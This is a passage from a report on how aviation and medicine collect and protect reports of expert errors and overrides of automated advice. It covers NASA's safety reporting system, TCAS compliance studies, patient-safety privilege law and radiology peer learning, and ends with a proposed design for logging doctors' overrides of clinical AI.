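| Main protection | The FAA can't use the report, and usually waives the penalty if it learns of the violation elsewhere | The FAA takes minor action at most, and the airline can't use the report for discipline | The FAA can't use the data to punish the airline or its pilots |
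| What voids it | A crime or an accident; a deliberate violation or a late report voids only the waiver | Crime, drugs, alcohol, lying, intentional disregard for safety, a late report or unfinished retraining | A criminal or deliberate act |

### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA first tried to collect reports itself, opening a program in spring 1975 after a TWA airliner crashed in Virginia the previous December, killing 92 people. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) reports that most aviation organizations opposed the program. Their members had cooperated with an earlier FAA study of near-collisions and believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The program also asked people to report their own violations to the FAA, which punishes violations.

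In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the job to NASA, which does aviation research but can't punish a pilot. The designers expected about 2,000 reports a year and got more than 5,000. This suggests that it matters who receives the reports, but around the same time the FAA also agreed to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database, and the aviation organizations then urged their members to take part.

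FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current procedure:

1. A pilot describes what happened on a form. A separate strip on the form holds the pilot's name and contact details.
2. NASA staff check whether the report involves a crime or an accident. If it does, they forward it with the name attached to the Justice Department or the accident investigators, and to the FAA.
3. For other reports, an analyst can contact the pilot with questions. In 1979, according to Eisenbraun, about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those people.
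4. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else in the report that could identify somebody.
5. Analysts look for hazards and publish what they find. One early bulletin led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick in the rain.

After the fourth step, NASA can no longer tell who wrote the report, but the pilot can prove that they wrote one. The system offers two protections. First, the FAA can't use the report, or anything it learns from the report, to punish anybody. Second, if the FAA hears about a violation in some other way, such as from an air traffic controller, the pilot can avoid a fine or suspension by producing the strip as proof, although the FAA may still record that a violation took place.

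The second protection has more conditions. The violation must have been accidental and must not reveal a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The pilot must also have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have become aware of it. A pilot who reports a deliberate violation doesn't get the waiver, but the FAA still can't use the report as evidence unless it describes a crime or an accident.

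### The dispute over immunity

The original waiver was more generous. A single report protected everybody involved in an incident, and the FAA had to drop its investigation once it learned of the report. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

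Pilots and controllers objected that people would stop reporting. A congressman who examined Bond's figures found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA about them within the 45 days allowed. In a sample of about 3,300 FAA inquiries, NASA had a matching report for only 175, and the waiver didn't apply to 21 of those.

The two sides compromised. The waiver now protects only the person who files the report, and the FAA continues its investigation. Reporting still grew. NASA received about 16,000 reports in the system's first three years. By about 2002, according to a history titled *ASRS*, the total had passed 558,000, which averages more than 20,000 a year after the compromise. Air traffic also grew a lot, so the narrower waiver may still have had an effect. But the figures suggest that people will keep reporting when they remain accountable for what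 others see them do, as long as the report itself can't be used against them.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how often something goes wrong. The article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, warns that people often treat the database as a valid statistical sample when it isn't one. The waiver skews the sample because pilots have the most to gain from reporting a mistake that somebody else noticed.

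### Airline safety action programs

In an ASAP, the pilot's employer and the regulator both read the report. FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAP)* (2000, since revised) explains how the programs work. The airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union sign an agreement. After a mistake, a pilot normally has 24 hours to report it. A committee with one representative from each party then decides whether the report qualifies for protection, what went wrong and how to fix it, which might mean retraining the pilot or changing a confusing procedure. The committee works by consensus, but if its members can't agree, the FAA's representative decides how to handle the report.

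If a pilot's report is the only evidence of a violation, the FAA normally takes no action. If there is enough independent evidence to prove the violation, the FAA sends the pilot a warning notice or a letter of correction. The airline may not use the contents of the report to start or support disciplinary action.

Unlike NASA, the committee can also make demands of the pilot, such as retraining. A pilot who doesn't complete the retraining to every member's satisfaction loses the protection, and the FAA can reopen the case. The FAA can also reopen a closed case if new evidence shows that the report should never have qualified.

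An ASAP has practical advantages over ASRS. Its committee knows the airline's routes and procedures, can ask the pilot follow-up questions and can get the airline to change something within weeks. But pilots have to trust two organizations that could harm their careers, and the rule against using the report for discipline doesn't settle whether the airline can act if it also learns about the mistake from someone else, such as a passenger or a mechanic.

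### Flight recordings and gatekeepers

A modern airliner records hundreds of measurements throughout each flight, including its speed, altitude, engine power and the position of its controls. In a FOQA program, the airline's software compares these with set limits and flags any flight that exceeds one, for example by descending too fast close to the ground. Analysts study the flagged flights, and trends across all flights, without knowing who was flying.

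When analysts need to know why something happened, they ask the gatekeeper, usually a pilot chosen by the union, who can connect a flight to its crew. The gatekeeper asks the crew what happened and gives the analysts the explanation without the names. After a set period, the airline deletes the information that connects the recording to the crew.

Under a 2001 rule, the FAA can't use data from an approved FOQA program to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The airline gives the FAA combined data from many flights. The rule applies only to the FAA, so pilots depend on an agreement between their union and the airline for protection from the airline itself. These agreements vary. A gatekeeper can't guarantee anonymity at a small airline, because a date and route may be enough to identify the crew.

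Of the three systems, FOQA is the most like a log of overrides, because it records what everybody does. It picks up mistakes that pilots didn't notice or would rather not mention. But a recording might show that an aircraft approached too fast without showing that a controller had asked the crew to keep their speed up. According to the SKYbrary article, many flight-data programs therefore give pilots an incentive to write a report when a recording triggers an alert. The airline then has a measurement of what happened and the pilot's account of why.

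### Four programs lapse

By the end of 2008, the FAA counted nearly 170 ASAPs at more than 70 companies. Yet AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) reports that Delta's program for pilots ended in 2006 and that those at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008.

The agreements expired every two years unless all the parties renewed them, and any party could withdraw at any time. At each of the four airlines, the company and the union disagreed about whether and when the airline could punish a pilot who had admitted a mistake in a report. All the companies and unions said they supported the program and wanted it back.

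Delta announced an agreement in January 2009. Its revised program resembled the one at Northwest Airlines, which Delta had merged with three months earlier. American restored its program that March. In Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009), the foundation's president called American's program "the last big program" to come back, so US Airways had presumably restored its own by then. Neither publication explains what the parties agreed about discipline, so it is hard to tell whether the airlines or the unions conceded.

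People in the industry drew different lessons. Billy Nolen, a safety manager at American, thought the problems would probably not have come up without the two-year renewals, and pointed out that FOQA has no such requirement. Rory Kay, the safety chairman of the largest US pilots' union, wanted to keep some kind of renewal because managers change and new ones have to earn pilots' trust. Both arguments are reasonable, because the chance to leave at renewal makes joining less risky for pilots but also lets either side use the program as leverage in a labor dispute.

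The lapses show that a regulator's promise of leniency isn't enough to keep a program going if pilots and their employer can't agree on discipline. But we can't tell from them how much fear of punishment reduces individual pilots' reporting, because it was unions and managers who let the agreements expire. Pilots could still report to NASA in the meantime, and AeroSafety World gives no figures for how many reports the airlines lost or whether flying became more dangerous.

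Courts also threatened the programs. In August 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. A federal court later ordered the release of Comair's ASAP reports, reasoning that Congress could have made them confidential but never had. The Flight Safety Foundation and others estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary programs would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. That figure is a guess by supporters of the programs, and American's pilots rejoined theirs only months after the ruling. In 2012 Congress barred the FAA from releasing such reports to the public, but that law doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering an airline to hand them over.

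### Collision-avoidance advisories

Pilots also get automated recommendations. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large passenger aircraft carry, tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals. If it calculates a risk of collision, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". A pilot deciding not to follow one is probably the closest parallel in aviation to a doctor overriding an AI.

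The rules are much stricter than in medicine. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from the airline trade association IATA and the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, tells pilots to follow an advisory immediately unless that would endanger the aircraft. They must do so even if a controller tells them otherwise. Only a few warnings, such as those for a stall or nearby ground, take priority over an advisory.

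This strictness makes sense even though many advisories turn out to be unnecessary. A mistaken override could cause a collision, while following an unnecessary advisory usually requires only a brief change of altitude. If the first harm is 1,000 times as large as the second, a pilot would have to be more than 99.9% sure that an advisory is unnecessary to justify overriding it. Few pilots could be that sure within the five seconds they have to react.

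Safety officials usually treat a deviation from an advisory as an error, and Eurocontrol lists unfollowed advisories among its five main operational risks. Hospitals, by contrast, expect doctors to override some alerts.

### Measuring compliance by radar

When ground radar contacts an aircraft, the aircraft's transponder can send back details of any advisory that TCAS is giving the crew. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used these messages to study a year of flights over the busiest part of Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. The study found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. The messages had too little detail to judge the pilots' response to 144 of them. For the other 1,032, the researchers compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed that the advisory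 required.

By this strict method, pilots had followed only 38% of the advisories, and 34% of the aircraft were moving opposite to the required direction. After 12 seconds, the figures were 55% and 17%. The number of advisories followed rose from 391 to 482 even though some had ended by then, so the smaller total doesn't explain the improvement.

Much of the improvement comes from simple physics. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, and TCAS tells the pilot to level off. International standards allow the pilot five seconds to react, after which the pilot should reduce the climb rate by about 480 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, a pilot who has followed the standards has been slowing the climb for three seconds and is still rising at about 650 feet per minute. The strict method can class this as an opposite response, even though the aircraft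 is level two seconds later.

After receiving comments on the first edition of the study, the researchers added a second method for checking whether the aircraft changed its vertical speed as much as it reasonably could have in the time available.

| Response | Strict method, 8 seconds | Strict method, 12 seconds | Adjusted method, 8 seconds | Adjusted method, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
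| Too weak, or none | 24% | 17% | 40% | 34% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The two methods give very different impressions of how dangerous the situation is. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international pilots' and controllers' federations (IFALPA and IFATCA), used the first edition to warn members that 34% of advisories led to maneuvers in the opposite direction. By the adjusted method, hardly any did. Michalski and Drozdowski think the strict method may count too many opposite responses, but say only recordings from the aircraft could settle which method is better.

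Compliance was still poor by either method, especially with advisories to climb or descend. By the strict method, pilots followed 22% of climb advisories after eight seconds and 21% after 12, so the extra time did not improve compliance.

### What radar leaves out

Radar avoids the reporting bias of ASRS and ASAPs because the transponder sends its message whether or not the pilot reports anything. The data include crews who complied, crews who didn't and crews who never realized they had responded too slowly. They leave out flights whose pilots could not receive a resolution advisory to follow or override. In a two-week sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 1.4% had no working TCAS and 0.6% had it in a mode that gives no resolution advisories.

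The data also don't show why a pilot deviated. The pilot may have seen the other aircraft, obeyed a controller or misunderstood the instruction. Many of the pilots with weak responses were probably trying to comply, so the 62% of advisories that pilots didn't follow correctly under the strict method is not an override rate.

Radar can still help test some explanations, such as the belief, common in aviation, that pilots ignore advisories mainly at low altitude, where other aircraft are easier to see. By the strict method, pilots followed only 4 of the 28 climb advisories above about 29,000 feet, a lower share than at any other altitude. The numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing the other aircraft isn't the whole explanation.

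Alert fatigue is also unlikely to be the main cause. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) calculate in *What's Going On Up There?* that an advisory occurred once in every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years, whereas a doctor may dismiss several medication alerts in a morning. Lack of practice seems a more plausible problem for pilots than habitual dismissal.

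The aircraft's recordings would give much finer detail. Airlines regularly use them to assess their crews but seldom share the results. Michalski and Drozdowski attribute this to logistical, commercial and legal obstacles. Keeping flight data inside the airline makes pilots more willing to accept being recorded, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the best evidence.

Radar does at least show how close the aircraft came. The average vertical distance at the closest point was 407 feet when pilots followed an advisory to descend and 60 feet when they did the opposite, but these averages come from only four and two cases. For advisories to stop climbing, the average was higher after "opposite" responses (872 feet) than after correct ones (615 feet). Most of the pilots who responded this way had leveled off late, and many had been approaching an altitude that already kept them clear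 of the other aircraft, so someone who read only the averages might wrongly conclude that it is safer to disobey.

### Using pilots' responses to improve TCAS

Designers have used evidence about pilots' behavior to change the recommendations. IATA and EUROCONTROL describe how monitoring of TCAS version 7.0 revealed problems that led to version 7.1. The old advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but the wording didn't make this clear, and some crews climbed or descended faster. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off".

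The change seems to have worked. Michalski and Drozdowski, who assumed that all the aircraft in their study had version 7.1, found by their adjusted method that only one of 759 responses to "level off" went the wrong way. There is no figure for the old wording by the same method, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But if the designers had treated every wrong response purely as pilot error, they might have ordered more training and kept the confusing wording.

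Airbus has built an autopilot mode that can fly the advisory itself, so the aircraft now follows the advisory unless the pilot intervenes. The pilot has to watch the autopilot and take over if it doesn't maintain the right vertical speed.

Response data can also show which recommendations pilots are likely to follow. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, analyzed 80,955 encounters that US radars recorded between 2008 and 2016. They looked only at advisories to climb or descend, and counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. This test is lenient, since the advisories call for 1,500 feet per minute. Even so, pilots passed it only 56% of the time.

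Their compliance depended heavily on the situation. Pilots complied 29% of the time when an advisory required them to reverse direction, for example to climb when they were descending, compared with about 71% otherwise. When they were also landing alongside another aircraft on a parallel runway, they complied only 7% of the time. Almost all of those advisories told them to climb, which would have meant abandoning the landing, and they could often see the other aircraft. US rules let pilots decline an advisory if they have definitely identified the aircraft that caused it and can stay safely clear of it. Many of these refusals may therefore have been correct overrides, based on visual information that TCAS could not take into account.

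Londner and Moss then simulated almost four million dangerous encounters. Engineers often test collision-avoidance systems by assuming that pilots always comply, or comply equally often in every situation. The estimated risk of a near-collision was higher when the simulation used a separate probability of compliance for each encounter than when it used the average. This was because pilots were less likely than average to comply in the encounters where complying would have helped most.

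A designer could use the same information to choose between recommendations. If descending would be slightly safer in theory but pilots are much more likely to obey an instruction to climb, "climb" may prevent more collisions. Londner and Moss suggest this as a possibility but don't report a system that does it. Other researchers have studied how to choose the best advisories when pilots may respond late or not at all. The FAA has also funded ACAS X, a successor to TCAS with improved logic for issuing advisories.

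The same method could mislead designers if they forgot why pilots deviate. On a parallel approach, a low response rate may mean the advisory is unnecessary, and the best change is to stop issuing it. In a real emergency, it may mean the instruction is hard to carry out, and the best change is to issue it earlier or word it better. The radar data look the same in both cases, so designers would need to ask pilots what happened.

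## What clinical incident reporting and peer review show

American hospitals, like aviation, have a protected reporting system. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps a doctor's report of a mistake out of court, but the doctor can still be punished for the mistake, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA can often avoid a penalty. Hospitals send these reports to patient safety organizations, which look for patterns across many hospitals and advise them on how to prevent harm.

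### What the 2005 Act protects

The legal term for the protected information is "patient safety work product". Under the U.S. Code's *Privilege and confidentiality protections*, courts and agencies can't subpoena it, with narrow exceptions such as evidence of a crime. The U.S. Code (2010) also forbids employers from firing people or refusing to promote them for reporting in good faith. This protection covers only the reporting, so a hospital that learned of the same mistake from the patient's chart could still discipline the doctor.

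Guidance from the US health department (HHS), *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), explains the limits of the Act's protection. Hospitals mostly create protected information by preparing it for a patient safety organization and sending it there. Protection starts when the hospital puts the information in its internal patient safety system, as long as it intends to send it. The Act doesn't protect original records, such as medical records and bills, or information the hospital collects for another purpose or because a regulator requires it.

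Some hospitals seem to have tried to get around this by copying a legally required record into the protected system, destroying the original and refusing to hand over the copy. HHS therefore decided that a copy loses its protection if the hospital no longer has the required original. The Act also doesn't protect the facts themselves, so a nurse who saw what happened can still testify about it.

### Override logs and separate comments

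The closest example in the guidance to an override log is a log for medical equipment. If a hospital keeps the log to maintain the equipment or to satisfy a regulator, the log is unprotected. If staff describe a possible malfunction after an incident, solely for a patient safety organization, that description can be protected. The same reasoning would probably divide up the records of the pneumonia case like this:

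| Record | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order for doxycycline | No | It belongs to the medical record |
| Log entry for the dismissed recommendation | Probably not | The software creates it in ordinary use |
| Reason typed into the alert window | Probably not | It is part of the same log |
| Separate note about the missing allergy, written only for the patient safety organization | Probably, if the hospital sends it | The doctor prepared it for reporting |
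| Analysis of many such notes inside the patient safety system | Probably | The Act covers this kind of analysis |

The separate note is the most useful of these for improving the software, but the hospital could lose its protection by sharing the note with the software's developer. The hospital could first remove everything that identifies people, but under the U.S. Code, information disclosed in this form is no longer privileged or confidential. The hospital can also take a note out of the protected system before reporting it and use it for something else, but that ends the protection too.

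Timing may matter as much as purpose. In *Marietta Gelanie Jones v. William Anthony Kitchen* (Bisig, 2025), the Kentucky Supreme Court considered the case of a patient who fell and broke her hip. She couldn't remember the fall, and her medical record didn't describe it. The hospital had two documents that did, an incident report from the same day and a later analysis of the causes. It had sent both to a patient safety organization.

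The court ordered the hospital to hand over the incident report, because state rules require hospitals to track incidents and the hospital's own policy required staff to report a fall before the end of their shift. But the court protected all of the later analysis, including the facts about the fall. A reason typed while dismissing an alert looks more like the incident report than the later analysis, especially if hospital policy requires a reason.

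Other courts have reached different results. According to Henry's *Iowa's highest court says error-reporting document is confidential*, the court protected an incident report but relied on a state law to do so. The AMA's *Court should respect privilege tied to Quality Related Event report* describes a case in which a doctor saw nothing abnormal on the brain scan of a patient who turned out to have had a massive stroke. The court refused to protect the hospital's report on the event, calling it "just a standard incident report." The AMA, the largest US doctors' association, argues that the 2005 Act covers such reports.

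Judges also disagree about how much to trust a hospital's account of why it wrote a document. Wilson Elser's *Pennsylvania Appellate Court Latest to Acknowledge PSQIA Privilege* reports that Pennsylvania's Superior Court upheld the privilege in July 2025 for documents that a hospital had produced solely within its patient safety system. In another Pennsylvania case, a dissenting judge objected that the majority had relied on a sworn statement from the hospital's own employee. This would matter for override comments because a hospital would usually want them both for the patient safety organization and for fixing the software. It is unclear whether a court would accept that the hospital had collected them "solely" for the first purpose.

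The uncertainty discourages hospitals from using the system. The health department's inspector general reports in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (HHS OIG, 2025) that some hospitals refuse to work with a patient safety organization because they don't trust the privilege to hold up in court. Others work with one but hold back reports. In 2022 only three of these organizations sent data to the national database, although a required data format and doubts about the database's usefulness also contributed.

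There is a case against broadening the privilege. Patient advocates told the inspector general that hospitals may report an event just to hide it from the family. Without the incident report, the Kentucky patient would have had to reconstruct her fall from the testimony of hospital staff.

### The Bawa-Garba case

England's National Health Service collects incident reports centrally, through Learn from Patient Safety Events, while American hospitals choose among about a hundred patient safety organizations. English law doesn't give these reports a privilege like the American one. In 2022, Parliament passed a law that restricts, with exceptions, the disclosure of material held by a national body that investigates patient safety. The law covers that body's investigations but not what doctors write about their own work.

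British doctors are expected to write reflections on their work, including their mistakes, as part of their professional development. In 2018 many of them came to believe that prosecutors had used such notes to convict a colleague. Bevan Brittan's *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare* (2018) summarizes the case. In 2011 six-year-old Jack Adcock developed sepsis and died. In 2015 a jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee pediatrician who had treated him, of gross negligence manslaughter. A tribunal suspended her but let her stay on the medical register. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court struck her off. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August.

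The government had meanwhile asked the surgeon Norman Williams to review how such cases affect patient safety. His review's report, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare* (2018), largely contradicts the rumor. The Medical Protection Society, Bawa-Garba's defense organization, told the review that nobody had shown the court or jury the reflective statement from her training portfolio. She shared some reflections herself at the later tribunal, to show what she had done to improve.

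The fear still had effects. According to evidence given to the review, some clinicians had stopped writing reflections or stopped reflecting on their practice altogether. A false rumor about override records could likewise make experts as reluctant to override an AI as a true one would.

Doctors probably also overestimated the risk of prosecution. Since 2013, prosecutors had dealt with 151 suspected cases of gross negligence manslaughter by healthcare professionals. Only seven had led to a prosecution, and 16 were still open. But an investigation can be very distressing even if the case never reaches court.

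The review rejected a legal privilege for reflections, reasoning that courts should consider any relevant evidence and that no other profession has such an exemption. Prosecutors said they could use reflective notes but were unlikely to. The GMC could demand information from doctors under investigation. There was no sign that it had ever demanded reflections, and it promised not to, but the review recommended changing the law to prevent it from doing so.

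This change is sensible, but it would remove only one of the ways a reflection could be used against a doctor. A commentator for BMJ doubted that the review's proposals would reassure doctors, because the proposals did so little to change how manslaughter law works. A hospital in England that collects override comments has the same difficulty reassuring doctors, because it can't promise that the comments won't be used in court.

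### How much harm goes unreported

Fear is only one reason hospital staff don't report incidents, and it may not be the main one. The best measurement comes from HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). For an earlier study, doctors reviewed the care of a national sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 and identified 302 cases in which care had harmed the patient. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured these cases.

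Hospitals answered for 293 of the cases of harm and had incident reports for 40 of them, or 14%. They had reports for only 2 of the 18 most serious cases, in which the patient died or was permanently disabled. Some hospitals may have failed to find old reports or been reluctant to release them, so the true figure could be somewhat higher. The 14% covers all harm from care, including side effects that nobody could have prevented, so it doesn't measure how often staff report errors.

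Hospital administrators explained why they thought each of the other cases had gone unreported. For 62% of all cases, they said staff probably hadn't seen the event as something to report. Often there was no obvious error, or the harm was a known side effect or very common. For another 25%, staff usually reported that type of event but hadn't this time. The administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report.

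The administrators didn't give fear as a reason. This is weak evidence that fear was unimportant, because they were guessing at other people's motives, and frightened staff may not confide in managers. The pattern of reports is more informative. Staff reported every fall in the sample, though falls can lead to lawsuits, as in Kentucky, but only 1 of 17 cases of catheter-related harm, such as infections. Hospitals train staff to report falls, while many see catheter infections as routine, so unclear definitions explain this difference better than fear does.

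Staff also had little reason to think reporting would change anything. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported cases, and only five led to a change in policy. The inspector general didn't test whether this discouraged reporting, but some of Allegheny County's hotline workers stopped giving feedback on the risk scores because they thought nobody was using it.

A follow-up study of patients discharged in October 2018 found that hospitals had captured 94 of 266 cases of harm (35%) and missed 49%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. It was unclear whether they had captured the remaining 16%. The increase from 14% in the earlier study doesn't show that staff had become more willing to report, because the new study also counted harm that hospitals found in other ways. Hospitals had detected 54% of the 94 cases by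 reviewing medical records and 40% by monitoring patients in real time.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm. In 46% of the missed cases, staff didn't consider the event to be harm. According to OR Manager (2025), staff couldn't distinguish the harm from the patient's underlying illness in 20% of cases, and in 8% they believed the hospital's systems should have flagged the harm.

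Making reports compulsory doesn't solve this on its own. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, of the 94 cases hospitals had captured and so already knew about, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to outside authorities, and they had reported only five.

An override log avoids much of the underreporting of overrides, because the software records them whether or not the doctor thinks they are worth reporting. But a hospital that doesn't review acceptances learns about missed errors only when somebody notices and reports them. If staff reported missed errors at the 14% rate, the hospital in the numerical example would learn of 56 of its 400.

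### Radiology's move from scores to peer learning

Radiologists regularly check one another's work, and many departments have changed how they do it to make colleagues more open about mistakes. The older method is scored peer review. The best-known version is RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology describes in *Understanding RADPEER*. A radiologist who reads a new scan often looks at the patient's earlier scans, and if they form an opinion about how a colleague interpreted them, they score that interpretation. The scale separates agreement, understandable misses and misses that most radiologists would have avoided, and it also records whether a miss mattered for the patient.

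Scored peer review in radiology gives reviewers a reason to be lenient, since a bad score goes on a colleague's record and that colleague may soon be scoring them. Larson, Broder and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* that in nearly 20 years nobody had shown scored review to be a valid measure of radiologists' performance or to have a meaningful effect on it.

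In peer learning, radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, including "great calls" in which a colleague spotted something difficult. The department discusses the cases without names or scores. RSNA's *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review* (2018) describes how Lahey Hospital and Medical Center switched from scored peer review in April 2017. Its radiologists submit cases anonymously, and the hospital doesn't use them to evaluate anybody's performance. The department reported 64 discrepancies in the last ten months of scoring, and reports increased in the ten months after the change.

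The increase in reports may not have come from removing scores, because Lahey also made submissions anonymous and began asking for good work as well as mistakes. Its staff had also just heard a great deal about why reporting matters. Any of these could have produced more reports, and no comparison department kept the old system.

Trinh, Boland and Khorasani (2019) compared scored review with a peer learning tool at a hospital that performs more than 620,000 radiology examinations a year. ARRS's *Electronic Peer Learning Tool Shown to Outperform Traditional Peer Review* (2018) reports that the tool significantly improved peer learning. The tool also sent alerts, showed radiologists what had happened to their patients and let them praise colleagues. These features may be good design, but they make it impossible to isolate the effect of dropping scores.

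The main measures in *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* (Sharpe, Huffman and colleagues, 2018) included how many "learning opportunities" radiologists submitted and how many improvement projects followed. The number of projects is the better measure, because a department can raise the number of submissions just by counting more kinds of cases.

Peer learning can also change how departments select cases. In *Implementation of a peer-learning program in an academic abdominal radiology practice* (2022), the old system picked cases at random, and reviewers read them without seeing the original report. Under peer learning, departments generally rely on cases that radiologists choose to submit. Suppose a department reads 10,000 scans and makes errors on 300. A perfect review of 500 random scans would find about 15 errors, while peer learning might bring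 in 60. The department would have four times as many errors to learn from, but it could no longer estimate its error rate. The random sample implies a rate of about 3%, but radiologists might submit 60 errors whether the department made 60 or 1,000.

Radiologists seem to like the change from peer review to peer learning. Radiology Business reports a survey by Kwak and colleagues in which 70% of 27 radiologists at one center preferred peer learning and nearly 26% preferred the old method. ARRS's *Pearls and Pitfalls of Peer Learning* describes a larger survey of 742 radiologists, nearly half of whom said they didn't learn enough from peer review. Their approval matters for a voluntary system, but it doesn't show that they now make fewer mistakes.

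Some departments require radiologists to submit cases. RSNA's *Peer Learning Across the Globe* reports that every radiologist at the University of Toronto submits one or two a month, with identities removed. When everybody has to submit something, a submission doesn't mark anyone out as careless. But the quota also fixes the number of submissions, so counting them wouldn't show whether errors had risen or fallen.

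The same meetings could cover disagreements between radiologists and AI. Finding a brain bleed that the AI missed would count as a great call, and wrongly dismissing the AI's alarm would give colleagues a case to learn from. Besides cases that radiologists volunteer, the department could draw cases at random from the software's log, including some in which the radiologist and the AI agreed.

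## Collecting overrides without judging the experts

Hospitals have to keep the logs that the law requires, but they can collect doctors' explanations separately and limit who reads them. In the pneumonia case, a workable design would go like this:

1. The doctor rejects amoxicillin, orders doxycycline and clicks a reason, "information missing from chart". The doctor can also add a comment.
2. The software writes the recommendation, the response, the order and the doctor's name to an operational log, which the hospital keeps for as long as the law requires.
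3. A copy goes to a separate learning dataset. Where the law allows, the reason and the comment go only there. A custodian outside the doctor's line management runs this dataset, replaces the doctor's name with a code and keeps the key that connects the two.
4. The custodian adds the patient's later outcome, removes identifying details and passes the entry to the developers.
5. Independent reviewers check a random sample of overrides and acceptances.
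6. The developers find that the software never asks about allergies missing from the chart. They add the question, retrain the model and test it on cases they kept out of training.
7. The custodian tells the doctor what changed.

The first step has to be quick. Singh and colleagues recommend one or two clicks, because even 10 seconds of form-filling would be intolerable. They estimate that a clinician in long-term care responds to 400 to 600 recommendations a week. At 10 seconds each, filling in forms for 500 recommendations would take 83 minutes.

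### The custodian and the limits on use

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, describes a similar arrangement for medical research in *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025). A data centre collects health records and gives researchers coded versions after a board approves their project. A separate "trust centre" keeps the key that links codes to people. If researchers discover a serious risk to a participant, the trust centre identifies the participant and their hospital contacts them. For override records, the codes would protect doctors as well as patients. Doctors should choose some of the board's members.

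A custodian who reports to the medical director would be independent in name only. A university, or a body appointed jointly by the hospital and its staff, would be better, especially if it had its own budget. Neither could refuse a valid court order, so the custodian should hold as little as possible and delete the key on a fixed schedule, except when a lawsuit is likely.

Before the hospital collects any data, it should state in writing that nobody may use the learning dataset for appraisals, pay or discipline. This would rule out the supervisor dashboard that Singh and colleagues want.

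The limits also have to cover the operational log, because a manager could count a doctor's overrides there without the custodian's help. The hospital could let managers open entries to investigate a complaint or an injury, but not run reports on named doctors. The system could record every search so that staff representatives can check whether managers follow these rules. Managers also shouldn't have access to the learning dataset, since they could match an entry's time and patient to the operational log and find the doctor's name.

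As with aviation's gatekeepers, the protection would not cover serious misconduct. The rules should list the exceptions, such as falsifying records, working while drunk or deliberately harming a patient. A vague exception for "unsafe overrides" would make the promise nearly worthless, because the hospital could cite it to unmask the doctor after any mistaken override, and 43% of overrides in the numerical example were mistaken. Two people, one of them chosen by staff, should have to agree before the custodian reveals a name.

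European law may also require the hospital to tell staff who will receive their comments. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. An EU agency had passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone. But the agency could identify the commenters, so its duty to tell them who would receive their comments applied when it collected them. The court was applying the privacy rules for EU institutions, which closely resemble those for hospitals.

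### Pseudonyms in a team of eight

Replacing names with codes does very little to hide people's identities in a small team. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors, seven men and one woman, who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students for a term. If the custodian of such a team's records included gender, everybody would know which code was the woman's.

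Even without such an obvious detail, three yes-or-no facts can single out one person among eight, because each can halve the number of candidates. For example, a hospital entry might show that the doctor was on the night shift, was a trainee and worked in the clinic on Tuesdays, and anyone with the duty roster could then work out who the doctor was.

datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* stresses that keeping the key from a recipient isn't enough if the recipient can reasonably identify people some other way. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the European guidelines also count outside information, such as social media posts, if the organization can get hold of it.

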